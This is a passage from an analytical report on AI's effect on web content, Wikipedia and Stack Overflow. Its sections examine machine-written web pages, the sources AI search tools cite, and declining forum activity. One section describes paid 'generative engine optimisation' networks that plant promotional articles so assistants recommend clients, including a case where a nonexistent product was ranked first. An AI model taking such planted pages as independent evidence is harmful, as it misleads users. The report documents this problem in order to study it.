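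The estimate is less certain than its stated range of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests. The second detector did little better than chance on web pages, so the result depends heavily on Open Pangram. The known texts also came largely from older models. The calculation allows for some change in the detector's performance, but the researchers had no labelled sample of recent web pages to measure it. If the detector misses more text from newer models than from older ones, the true share is higher.

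In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center analysis, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and detector but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, compared with Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% for pages entirely in English. Among the pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for detector errors, and they seem to have used a stricter setting, since theirs flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021. If both figures are right about the same pages, the stricter setting must have missed around 70% of the machine-written ones. That is possible, but the two teams probably also counted somewhat different pages. The share of machine-written pages is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three.

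They agree much better about where machine-written text is rare:

| Type of web address | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Visokay and colleagues also sorted websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. On the most central sites, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central. The gap barely changed when they adjusted for language, page length and type of web address. Someone who checks an answer on a major site is therefore less than half as likely to land on a machine-written page as someone who checks an obscure one. Not all central sites are reference works. The top group includes Harvard and the European Union but also Yahoo and WordPress.org. For official facts, a government web address is a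 better guide than prominence. These figures leave out much of social media, so they are little help in judging Reddit, and they don't include a separate number for Wikipedia.

The gap helps least with obscure facts. The least central group consists mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, which are often the only sources for facts such as when a minor bridge opened. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that language models make more mistakes on facts that rarely appear in their training text. Checking the chatbot answers that most need it therefore often means relying on the part of the web with the most machine-written pages. Even there, by this estimate, nearly three-quarters of pages contain no AI text.

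### What AI search tools cite

Many people check an AI tool's answer by opening its links, so it also matters which pages these tools cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions that real users had asked about politics, health and the environment, selected for their relevance to the United States. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and a commercial version of the Pangram detector classified about 16% of those as machine-written.

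Copilot had the highest share of sources flagged as machine-written, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because it matches the number of flagged pages divided by all the pages ChatGPT cited, including any the researchers could not read. If about 73% of its sources were readable, as in the whole collection, the share would be 10%.

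The detector probably missed some machine-written pages. It made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 machine-written test texts, but it classified 31% of 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written as human-written. People may have written some of those articles, so 31% is an upper estimate of the share it missed in that sample.

A 16% share is not obviously alarming when perhaps a quarter of the web is machine-written. The tools may even cite human-written pages more often than a random draw would, although the two studies used different versions of the detector and different sets of pages. The tools also relied heavily on established sources: they cited Wikipedia most, and government sites received a third of the citations to the 25 most-cited sites. Those 25 sites supplied only 2.9% of the machine-written pages. Most of the rest were scattered across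 sites that the tools seldom cited, which makes them hard to block one by one.

Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the cited pages were accurate. In their results, the tools cited 28 machine-written pages from factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". A reader who follows a chatbot's link to that site to check its answer is in effect asking a second AI system, which may itself be wrong.

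### An experiment with rewritten pages

If people keep filling the web with rewritten versions of existing pages, search results could come to consist mostly of copies. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated this process in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten web pages for each from Google. A small language model then combined random selections of those pages into 20 new articles per question, in the style of web pages written to rank highly in search results. They added the new articles one at a time. After each addition, software picked the ten best-matching pages, and a language model wrote an answer from them.

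These are the results with a standard ranking method based on matching words:

| Machine-written share of all pages | Share of the top ten | Share of cited pages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 69% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 69% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 68% |

With a language model doing the ranking, the machine-written share of the top ten also reached 80%, and answer accuracy rose slightly, from 68% to 70%. Accuracy didn't fall because the researchers made each machine-written page from several originals, which gave it more chances to include the right answer. By their automated check, 66.8% of the machine-written pages were correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals.

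These search results showed no problem with accuracy, but eight of the ten pages were now rewrites of the same few originals. A wrong date on several originals could spread to many new pages without anyone making a new mistake, and a reader who compared five results could easily be comparing five copies. Yu and colleagues call this a collapse, which accurately describes the variety of sources but not the quality of the answers.

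The simulation also kept all ten original pages in place. On the real web, owners might stop updating such pages once readers go elsewhere, and the rewrites would then preserve whatever the originals last contained. The experiment did not test how that would affect accuracy.

In a second simulation, the new pages contained deliberately altered facts. With the word-matching method, these pages took up as much as 24% of the top ten results, while the language-model ranker kept nearly all of them out. The model writing the answers rarely cited them in either case, and accuracy with the word-matching method fell only from 68% to 66%. In these tests, AI search handled misleading pages fairly well but did nothing to preserve independence.

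### A bicycle ranking that seemed to confirm itself

Circular sourcing is hard to document because someone has to trace both the answer and the pages that appear to confirm it. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to documenting it with a case from China, a network of accounts that publishes promotional articles for clients who want AI assistants to recommend their products. One apparent client makes road bikes.

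1. Since June 2024, accounts in the network have published 1,185 promotional articles naming this brand. Many describe the market as "one king and four queens", with the brand as king. On Bilibili, a Chinese video platform that also hosts articles, the phrase appears in the titles of 254 articles from 107 accounts.

2. The researchers asked Wenxin, an assistant made by the Chinese search company Baidu, to rank road-bike brands. In two of three attempts it described the same king and four queens. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the ranking in their titles.

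3. A user who doubts this answer might open the references or search Bilibili for the phrase. She would find article after article, from accounts with different names, giving the same ranking.

4. If she counts each article as a separate confirmation, she will become far too confident. Suppose she starts out 80% sure and finds ten articles that agree. If she thinks each had only an even chance of repeating a wrong ranking, her confidence should rise above 99.9%. But if all ten came from the campaign behind Wenxin's answer, they add nothing, and she should still be 80% sure.

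Tang and colleagues documented the first two steps, and the other two follow from what a user would find. The case does not show that the ranking is false, and the user would have the same problem if people had written every article. The articles are useless as a check on Wenxin's answer because the answer drew on the same campaign. Here the claim passed from the articles to the assistant. For the process to become circular, someone would have to publish Wenxin's ranking as a new article, which another assistant could then cite.

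### Pages planted for AI systems to cite

Companies openly sell this kind of promotion under the name "generative engine optimisation". They publish articles on platforms that AI assistants search, usually as ranked lists that answer a buyer's likely question. In March 2026 a national consumer-rights programme in China showed that one such service took only days to get major assistants to recommend a nonexistent product as the best of its kind.

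Tang and colleagues studied a network of at least 3,755 accounts. Those they analysed in detail had published some 466,000 promotional articles. The researchers put buyers' questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and traced the pages cited in the answers. Of the cited pages they could retrieve, 4.5% came from accounts they had identified as part of the network. The share rises to 20% when any page that mentions the client is also counted, but that includes some genuine coverage.

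In a larger set of questions, eight of the assistants named the network's client in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for a leading brand in the same category. That rate is high for little-known companies, but it doesn't prove that the articles were the cause, since the assistants might have named some of the companies anyway. The researchers also chose questions that the network's articles targeted, so the percentages don't apply to AI answers in general. They had to infer which articles someone had paid for, except for two that they had ordered themselves to promote a fictitious company.

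As with spam in product reviews, this mainly affects questions whose answers can make a company money. Nearly all the promotion was for ordinary goods and services, though these included health products and financial services, where bad advice can do real harm. Companies have little reason to pay for articles about facts with no commercial value, such as the opening date of a bridge.

Readers are poorly placed to spot planted pages because each one looks like an ordinary article, often from an account that presents itself as a news outlet or an expert. Coordination becomes visible only when someone compares many accounts over time. Tang and colleagues argue that filtering individual articles will not be enough, and that defenders need to examine the accounts and platforms behind them. Platforms and AI developers hold the records needed to do this, while a reader checking one answer sees only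 the page she has opened.

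## Wikipedia: fewer readers, and the volunteers who correct it

Wikipedia readers can see every earlier version of an article and which account made each change, whereas readers of a planted article can rarely find out who paid for it or how its text has changed. Volunteers, who all started out as readers, use Wikipedia's record to find and undo mistakes. If AI answers keep readers away, fewer people may notice and fix errors. The evidence that Wikipedia has lost some readers to AI answers is fairly good, but the evidence that it has lost editors or accuracy as a result is much weaker.

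### How volunteers catch an error

Suppose someone changes the opening year in the article on the Ostrey bridge from 1913 to 1931. The edit appears at once in a public list of recent changes, where volunteers known as patrollers look for vandalism and mistakes. It also appears on the watchlist of any editor who follows the article. An editor who finds the change suspicious can open the source in the footnote, see that it gives 1913, and restore the old version. If the person who made the change objects, the two can argue about it on the article's public talk page.

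*Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, reports that bots, programs that edit automatically, make as many as 16.5% of the edits to the English edition. But a bot that removes obscenities won't catch a plausible wrong year. That usually takes a person, and experienced editors are short of time. According to the review, they already spend much of it on quality checks and administration, including approving newcomers' articles.

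If the patrollers miss the change, it stays until a reader who knows better corrects it. The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, also depends largely on readers' donations. Claessens (2026), in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*, reports that at its Wikimania conference in July 2026 the Foundation presented a strategy for dealing with AI services, which it says draw heavily on Wikipedia without always sending back readers, contributors or revenue.

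Some evidence suggests that volunteers respond to the size of their audience. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, cite an earlier natural experiment at Chinese Wikipedia. When the Chinese government blocked the site, contributors outside the mainland could still edit, but they wrote less. The block removed a large part of the audience overnight, so it is a poor guide to the effect of losing a few per cent of readers.

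### An 8% fall that bots had hidden

In October 2025, Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation reported in a blog post that human page views across all languages were about 8% lower than in the same months a year earlier. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, the Foundation noticed a surge of visits from Brazil in May 2025 that turned out to come from bots built to look like people. Traffic had seemed to be holding up until the Foundation tightened its detection rules, which eliminated the surge and revealed the decline.

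Relatively few disguised bots could hide an 8% fall in human views. Pew Research Center (2026) put human views at about 508 million a day on average over the past decade, and bot views at more than 88 billion in 2025, or about 240 million a day. An 8% fall in human views is about 41 million a day, so counting one bot view in six as human would hide it.

When Pew counted views, it dropped any page that got less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from mobile devices, because real readers use a mix of devices. It also dropped the article on Cleopatra, whose count was inflated because Google's voice assistant used her as an example query.

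The accuracy of the 8% figure therefore depends on how well the Foundation detects bots. Bots that still escape detection would make the true fall larger. But the Foundation's revised counts begin in April 2025, so any disguised bots visiting in 2024 would have inflated the figure used for comparison, and the true fall would be smaller. The Foundation blames AI search and social media, but a year-on-year total can't show how much of the fall each caused, or how much came from an ordinary change in what people want to look up.

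### What AI Overviews did to visits from search

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tried to isolate the effect of one AI product. Google launched AI Overviews for all US users in May 2024 but did not begin rolling them out in the European Union until March 2025. For the rest of 2024, many readers of English Wikipedia were seeing Overviews while most readers of the German and French editions were not. In the October 2026 version of their paper, the comparison works like this:

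1. They matched articles that exist in two languages, which gave 499,927 English–German pairs and 530,873 English–French pairs. Both articles in a pair had to have published search traffic in every month from December 2023 to April 2024.

2. For each article, they took the number of visits a month that came directly from search engines, from December 2023 to December 2024.

3. They calculated how much the English articles' search visits changed after the launch, as a proportion of the earlier level, and did the same for the German or French versions.

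4. They treated the gap between the two changes as the effect of Overviews. If search visits to the English articles had fallen to 90% of their old level and visits to the German ones to 95%, the estimated effect would be 0.90/0.95 − 1, or a fall of about 5%.

The comparison uses the same articles in both editions, so an event that draws both English and German readers to an article largely cancels out. The method assumes that search visits to the two editions would have followed the same trend if Google had not launched Overviews.

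Search visits to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45% relative to the German edition and 4.82% relative to the French. The English articles were getting about 1.85 billion search visits a month after the launch, so the estimates imply a loss of roughly 100 million a month. This excludes the further articles those visitors would have opened.

The result passes several sensible tests. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan pretended that the launch had happened two months earlier than it did, they found no significant fall. Wikimedia doesn't publish very small counts, but filling in the missing counts in different ways barely changed the estimates.

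The choice of comparison language matters much more. Compared with Japanese, the estimated fall from May to July 2024 is 16.5%. School calendars might explain part of that, since Japanese pupils are in class for most of those months while many American ones are on holiday, but this is a guess. The French comparison is also uncertain. Search visits to the English articles had been growing slightly relative to the French ones before the launch, and if that growth would have continued without the launch, the fall is 10 or 11%. So about 5% is a reasonable headline figure, but it could easily be too low.

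Two other facts suggest a larger effect on the readers who saw Overviews. Many of English Wikipedia's readers around the world did not have the feature for much of 2024, and Google showed Overviews on fewer searches then than it does now. These facts help explain why 5% is so far below the 19% fall in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured among US desktop users in early 2026. Wikipedia may also lose less than other sites because Overviews cite it so often. Southern notes that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure.

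### Why the estimate fell from 15% to 5%

People still cite an earlier version of the study, from April 2026, which put the fall at about 15%. The two versions differ in almost every important choice:

| | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Daily page views from all sources | Monthly visits from search engines |
| Comparison languages | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Portuguese | German, French |
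| English articles | 52,262 | About 500,000 and 531,000 |
| Start of the effect | 22 March 2024 (first US tests) | May 2024 (full US launch) |
| End of the data | 14 August 2024 | December 2024 |
| Main comparison | Number of views lost | Percentage of visits lost |
| Estimated fall | About 15% | 5.45% and 4.82% |

The switch from numbers to percentages probably matters most. In the April data, the average English article went from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242 views, or 16.6%. The average article in the comparison languages went from about 153 to 133, a loss of about 21 views, or 13.5%. In the April model, the effect of Overviews was the English loss of 242 views minus the comparison loss of 21, which leaves 221 views, or 15% of the English total. This assumes that without Overviews, an English article with 1,458 daily views would have lost the same 21 views as one in the comparison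 languages with 153.

It seems more natural to assume that both would have lost the same percentage. On that assumption, the English articles did only about 3.6% worse than the others. A proportional model of this kind, one of the April version's robustness checks, gave 3.5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan preferred absolute numbers partly because publishers earn per view. That is a fair reason to care about lost views, but it doesn't make the assumption about the missing 21 more plausible.

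The April version also split the fall by topic, from 19.6% for culture to 7.4% for science and technology. These figures have the same problem as the 15% figure, so their sizes are unreliable. Their order still makes sense if a short summary is enough for someone who wants an actor's age but not for someone trying to understand a theorem.

### Why the 8% and the 5% measure different things

The Foundation's 8% covers all human views in every language and changes from any cause, while the 5% covers only arrivals from search at English Wikipedia, and only the part of the change that Overviews seem to have caused. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't show that something else caused the remaining 3%.

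The two figures also cover different periods. The 8% compares months in 2025 with the same months in 2024, when Overviews were already running in the United States, so the Foundation's baseline already includes part of the loss that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured. They cite industry estimates that 70 to 80% of Wikipedia's incoming traffic comes from search, so a 5% fall in search visits would reduce total visits by around 4%.

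Neither figure measures checking, since page views don't record why someone came.

### Readers and editors after ChatGPT

Before Overviews, ChatGPT could already replace a visit to Wikipedia. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, compared activity before and after ChatGPT's release in twelve languages. Page views were significantly lower afterwards only in Swedish. The number of editors changed in five languages, but it is hard to attribute this to ChatGPT because it was not available in three of them (Russian, Uzbek and Vietnamese). King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain warn researchers* adds that Wikipedia usage grew more slowly in languages where people could use ChatGPT than in those where they couldn't.

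A total can hide a loss on the articles that a chatbot replaces best. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked for such a loss. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of 2023, write encyclopedia articles from thousands of Wikipedia titles, and used software to score how closely each resembled the real article. They then split 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020 into two groups at the median score, and compared the year before ChatGPT's launch with the year after.

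Among articles up to six months old, the ones that ChatGPT could imitate got about 29,000 fewer views a month than the others. They also got about seven fewer edits a month, though the margin of error runs from 14 fewer to slightly more. For articles older than ten months, the difference in edits was close to zero. Lyu and colleagues call the evidence on editing suggestive, which seems right.

Even the result on views may not be due to ChatGPT. Activity hardly changed on the articles that ChatGPT could imitate, and the gap opened because the other articles gained views and edits. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so many of the articles it imitated badly were probably about later events. Big news stories in 2023 could have produced the gap even if nobody left Wikipedia for a chatbot. The sample also includes only popular articles, which many people watch, and errors are more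 likely to survive in obscure ones.

The most recent long-run evidence on the number of editors comes from *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), which analysed English Wikipedia's edit records up to July 2025. By then, monthly edits to articles had fallen by about 55% and the number of people making them each month by 69%. But edits peaked around 2007, fifteen years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started the decline. The busiest 1% of editors now make a larger share of article edits than they used to.

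The paper's total of 18.2 billion edits looks too high, since English Wikipedia only reached its billionth edit in January 2021. The percentages may still be right if the overcount is proportionally the same each year. The paper also excludes 233 million edits made without an account. It gives their share as 1.28% of all edits, but they would be closer to a fifth of a realistic total. Excluding them matters here because a reader who fixes a single wrong date often does so without registering.

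Reeves and colleagues also looked for a change after ChatGPT's release. Compared with edits to articles, edits to policy pages dropped by 22% and edits to policy discussions by 25%. They found almost no lasting change in the trends. Their model seems to give all parts of the site a common trend, so a decline in policy work that began years earlier could look like a sudden drop in 2022. More importantly, because they measured changes relative to article editing, they would have found no effect if ChatGPT had reduced all kinds of editing equally.

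Nobody has shown that AI has reduced the editing of Wikipedia articles, or ruled it out. Lyu and colleagues warn that editors may react more slowly than readers. No study seems to have measured whether errors now stay up longer than before ChatGPT, which matters most to someone using Wikipedia to check an answer.

### Machine-written articles and invented references

AI also adds to editors' work. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, cites estimates from detection software that a growing share of new Wikipedia articles contains machine-written text. New articles are a small part of Wikipedia, which has more than 65 million articles across all languages, but they have been checked the least.

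Editors find some machine-written articles easily. A careless contributor may paste in the chatbot's closing offer to expand the text, or leave a blank for a date the model didn't supply. Other articles cite nonexistent papers, with a convincing author, title and journal produced by the language model. An editor can check a reference by searching for its title or entering its identification number. If the reference is invented, this turns up nothing or an unrelated work.

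A real reference that doesn't support the sentence it follows is much harder to catch, because someone has to read the source. If a model writes an article with twenty references in a minute, and an editor needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes an hour. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* describes research suggesting that language models make complicated editing tasks easier to attempt but leave editors to evaluate and verify the output.

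English Wikipedia has responded with stricter rules. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete an article without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs, such as nonexistent references, that a language model wrote it and no person reviewed it. In March 2026, after what Reeves and colleagues call a long and at times heated series of discussions, editors decided to block content written by language models. Other language editions set their own rules.

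A ban lets editors remove an AI-written passage without proving it wrong, but they still have to recognise it, and the ones they miss will be fluent articles with real references. A count of deletions doesn't measure how many of those there are. Each one can also do more harm than a bad page on an obscure site, because AI search tools often cite Wikipedia. A chatbot's mistake in an article could easily lead to circular sourcing.

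### Why a modest loss of readers may do little harm

If 8% of readers stop visiting Wikipedia, the article on the bridge will still give the year as 1913, and anyone who doubts a chatbot can still check it there for free. Many of the lost visitors probably wanted a quick fact and would never have edited anything.

By a rough calculation, an 8% loss of views should slow readers' corrections only slightly. Suppose one reader in 10,000 notices a particular error and fixes it. On an article with 300 views a day, the error lasts 33 days on average. With 8% fewer views, it lasts 36. If the Ostrey article gets three views a day, the average wait goes from about nine years to about ten. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but the proportions would be the same at any rate. An article's obscurity matters far more than the recent fall in traffic, and Wikipedia's obscure articles had few readers long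 before AI Overviews.

The calculation leaves out people who read Wikipedia's content elsewhere. Someone who gets the bridge's date from an Overview based on the article can be misled by an error in it as easily as a visitor to Wikipedia can. She may instead know the right date, but the Overview has no edit button. She can send feedback to Google, which doesn't correct the article, or find the page on Wikipedia and fix it.

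It also leaves out the patrollers, who catch many errors before readers see them. Reeves and colleagues worry that the small core of editors who now do so much of the work may burn out or leave. If a tenth of that core stopped patrolling, accuracy could suffer much more than if a tenth of the readers left, and the traffic figures would not show it.

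## Stack Overflow and Reddit: a forum that lost its questions and one that did not

Wikipedia's articles stay up when readers leave, but a forum gets new pages only when people ask questions in public, and they can now ask a chatbot instead. Stack Overflow, the best-known question-and-answer site for programmers, receives over 99% fewer new questions than it did in 2014, with the steepest decline coming after ChatGPT's release. Reddit, which has more than 100,000 discussion communities, shows no similar decline in those where people ask for practical advice.

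### How strangers correct an answer

Suppose a member of the Ostrey history society wants a program that calculates the age of every bridge in the county. A chatbot gives her code that counts the days since each bridge opened and divides by 365. The code runs and the ages look sensible, but the calculation ignores leap years, so it would have put the centenary of the 1913 bridge 25 days early.

If someone had posted that code on Stack Overflow, other programmers would have seen it, including some who had once made the same mistake. One might have commented on leap years, and another might have posted a working version. Readers vote on answers, and the site puts those with the most votes near the top. The history society member could find the exchange through a search engine years later and use the correction without asking anything herself.

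When someone asks a chatbot a question, only that person sees the answer. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that no community scrutinises these private exchanges and no searchable archive preserves them.

Forum answers can be wrong too, and voters sometimes favour a quick answer over a correct one.

### Settling the question counts

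PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports monthly totals from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public database that includes Stack Overflow's posts. Programmers posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, about 47 a day. The June 2026 total was even lower, at 1,076.

| Period | New questions | Change from previous year |
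|---|---|---|
| 2016 (busiest year) | 2,183,926 | – |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | – |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | – |

Several published figures for the past two years contradict these. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) put the volume at about 300 questions a month. The story was online by 5 January 2026, and that month ended with 2,910 questions, or 94 a day, so the 300 must cover only the first few days.

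Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 questions for December 2025, while PPC Land gives 3,314. The Data Explorer's ordinary table leaves out deleted questions, and people keep deleting questions for months after they are posted, so later counts of the same month are lower. *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI* (jpluimers, 2026) shows that another table includes deleted questions and so gives higher totals. Deletions probably also explain why *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 25,566 questions for December 2024, while PPC Land gives 17,938.

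PPC Land adds to the confusion by reporting that monthly volume had fallen "under 50,000" in January 2026. The January figure was 2,910, so the report is technically correct, but it makes the fall between January and July look thirtyfold when it was about twofold.

The developer's essay *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* cross-checks this with data from the site's official programming interface, which show 207,189 questions for March 2014 and 1,346 for July 2026. By either count, questions fell more than 99% from the peak.

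### The decline before ChatGPT

Stack Overflow was shrinking well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The annual number of questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, or about 8% a year.

The usual explanation for Stack Overflow's loss of questions is moderation. The site's founders wanted each question to be useful ten years later, like an encyclopedia entry, so moderators closed duplicates and questions they considered poor. They became more efficient at this in 2014. Moderators could close a newcomer's question within minutes and link to an eight-year-old discussion of a slightly different problem. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. In April 2018, a Stack Overflow vice-president publicly admitted that too many people found the site "hostile or elitist".

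Saturation probably contributed to the decline as well. jpluimers argues that programmers had already asked most of the basic questions on each topic, that few new languages had become popular, and that many discussions had moved to GitHub, a site where programmers store and develop software. Programmers did not need to repeat a question that someone had answered well in 2012. This part of the decline did not harm people checking an answer, since they could still read the old page.

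If the 8% annual decline had continued after 2022, programmers would have asked about a million questions in 2025, rather than 109,000. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate to explain most of that gap, but Poleg warns in *Questions Humans Still Ask* against attributing the whole fall to generative AI. In June 2023, Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators went on strike after the company privately told them to stop flagging AI-written posts. A shrinking forum can also lose its remaining users, because people have less reason to ask if they expect no reply. Separating ChatGPT's effect from these others requires comparing Stack Overflow with similar forums.

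### A comparison with Russian, Chinese and mathematics forums

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with similar forums that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. It uses Stack Overflow's Russian-language edition and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming forum, because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. It also uses two mathematics forums, because the free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time.

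They counted posts, meaning questions and answers together, each week from January 2022 to May 2023, and fitted this model:

log(posts) = the forum's usual level + that week's effect on all forums + *β* × *T*

*T* is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise. If holidays make every forum quieter, the weekly term accounts for that, and *β* measures only the change specific to Stack Overflow. The estimate of *β* was −0.163, and e^−0.163 is 0.85, so posting was about 15% lower than the comparison predicts, averaged over the six months after the release. The gap widened as more people started using ChatGPT and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

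The 25% fall covers questions and answers together, though people often quote it as a fall in questions. Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, with a margin of error that just includes zero, so answers must have fallen more.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25% estimate a lower bound, since some Russian and Chinese programmers got access to ChatGPT anyway and posted less on their own forums. That holds only if nothing else reduced posting on Stack Overflow in particular during those months. The moderators' strike began just after the data end, so it doesn't affect the estimate. The pattern across programming languages also points to ChatGPT. Posting fell most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had the most training text. Unfriendly moderation would not obviously have driven away Python programmers faster than others.

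They also tested whether ChatGPT had reduced only the number of bad questions. They found no detectable change in the up-votes or down-votes that posts received in their first five weeks. Experienced users posted less, as did beginners. Posts fell by 8% among first-time posters, by about 22% among people with one to a hundred earlier posts, and by 15% among those with more than a hundred.

Votes are a limited measure of quality because they reflect what other users like and may miss a subtle error. But the result suggests that Stack Overflow lost good posts along with bad ones, and these could easily have included a post that would have exposed a chatbot's mistake.

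### Which questions disappeared

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to sort Stack Overflow questions from late 2020 to late 2025 by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, about a third of Python questions were basic. Three years later, about 7% were, while the share of advanced questions had risen from 15% to 53.8%. The code in the questions also became more complex.

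The share of advanced questions rose while the total number of questions collapsed. If 15% of questions across the whole site were advanced in 2022, programmers were asking about 16,700 advanced questions a month. If 53.8% were advanced in December 2025, they asked about 1,800 that month. That would be a fall of nearly 90%, which is less than the fall in easy questions but too large to say, as Han and colleagues do, that complex knowledge "persists".

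The same study found that the share of questions shifted from topics with many earlier questions to topics with few. Han and colleagues found no similar shift when they ran the analysis on 2019 to 2022, which strengthens the link with AI. They also report that the loss of easy questions was concentrated in well-covered topics, but the evidence for this is weaker. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions dropped by 0.13 percentage points in well-covered topics and by 0.11 in sparsely covered ones. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the two estimates are nearly the same size, and the second is based on far fewer questions.

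Other work suggests that the remaining, harder questions also concern newer topics. Kim and colleagues studied users who had mainly answered questions in the year before ChatGPT's release. Over the following year, these users asked roughly as many questions as before, but more of the questions were about new and fast-growing topics. Pang and colleagues cite earlier research in which casual users' questions also became more novel.

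Losing the common questions first does the least harm to someone checking a chatbot, because chatbots make fewer mistakes on common problems and the archive already covers those. Stack Overflow still gets questions about new and obscure tools, but at 47 a day across every language and tool, many problems will never come up.

### Fewer answers from regulars, and some from chatbots

Those regular answerers, about 2% of the users Kim and colleagues studied, wrote significantly fewer answers after ChatGPT's release. People who had mostly asked questions wrote more answers than before.

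This change may be less healthy than it sounds, because the former askers may not have written their own answers. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, answer some 54,600 Stack Overflow questions and measured how closely people's answers resembled its replies. After ChatGPT's release, former askers' answers became more similar to GPT-3.5's. People asking questions also accepted a smaller share of those answers as solutions, while accepting more of the regulars' answers. One would expect the increased similarity if some people had pasted in chatbot replies, but it doesn't prove that anyone did.

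Stack Overflow effectively banned ChatGPT's answers within a week of its release. People broke the rule, and in May 2023 the company told moderators not to flag AI content. A programmer who doubts ChatGPT and checks Stack Overflow may therefore find an answer that ChatGPT wrote. If that answer makes the same mistake, such as dividing by 365, she will take the agreement as confirmation.

### Reddit's advice communities

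Unlike Stack Overflow, Reddit did not lose its questions. People still ask its communities about leases, tax forms, broken computers and symptoms, even though chatbots answer these questions too.

Burtch, Lee and Chen compared the two sites in 2024. According to the summary by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, posting on Stack Overflow fell by roughly 20% within 15 weeks of ChatGPT's release. Pang and colleagues add that daily visits fell by 12%. Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers, and they credited the stronger social ties there. The comparison is useful because both sites covered the same subject. Its weakness is that each community was compared with itself a year earlier, so a long-running trend could hide an effect or create a false one.

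Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tried to fix this. They studied 26 communities where a chatbot could supply the answer directly, including ones for legal advice, technical support and learning Python. Their comparison group was 90 hobby communities, on subjects such as knitting and houseplants, where people mostly post photographs and projects. They compared posts from December 2022 to May 2023 with posts from the same six months a year earlier.

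Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, with a margin of error from a 3.4% fall to a 14.5% rise. This is evidence against the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn reported for Reddit advice communities in 2025. However, Ibrahim and Zaki calculated beforehand that their design could reliably detect only a fall of about 14% or more, and the margin of error excludes falls larger than 3.4% partly because the estimate came out positive. The study would clearly have detected a collapse like Stack Overflow's, but it could have missed a fall of 2 or 3%.

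They also repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect was zero. The false effects averaged close to zero for the advice communities, but not for six communities devoted to idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations. Those six had been losing about 18% of their posts a year relative to the hobby groups for at least five years before ChatGPT's release. The loss after the release was 18.3%, so ChatGPT made no visible difference to the rate.

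The first six months could have been too early to see an effect. When Ibrahim and Zaki compared 2021–22 with 2024–25, posts in the advice communities had risen by 24% relative to the hobby groups. They don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and launched AI Overviews in the meantime. But if ChatGPT had caused a delayed fall of 8.3%, other causes would have had to raise the number of posts by about a third to produce the 24% rise.

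### Whether people still write the posts

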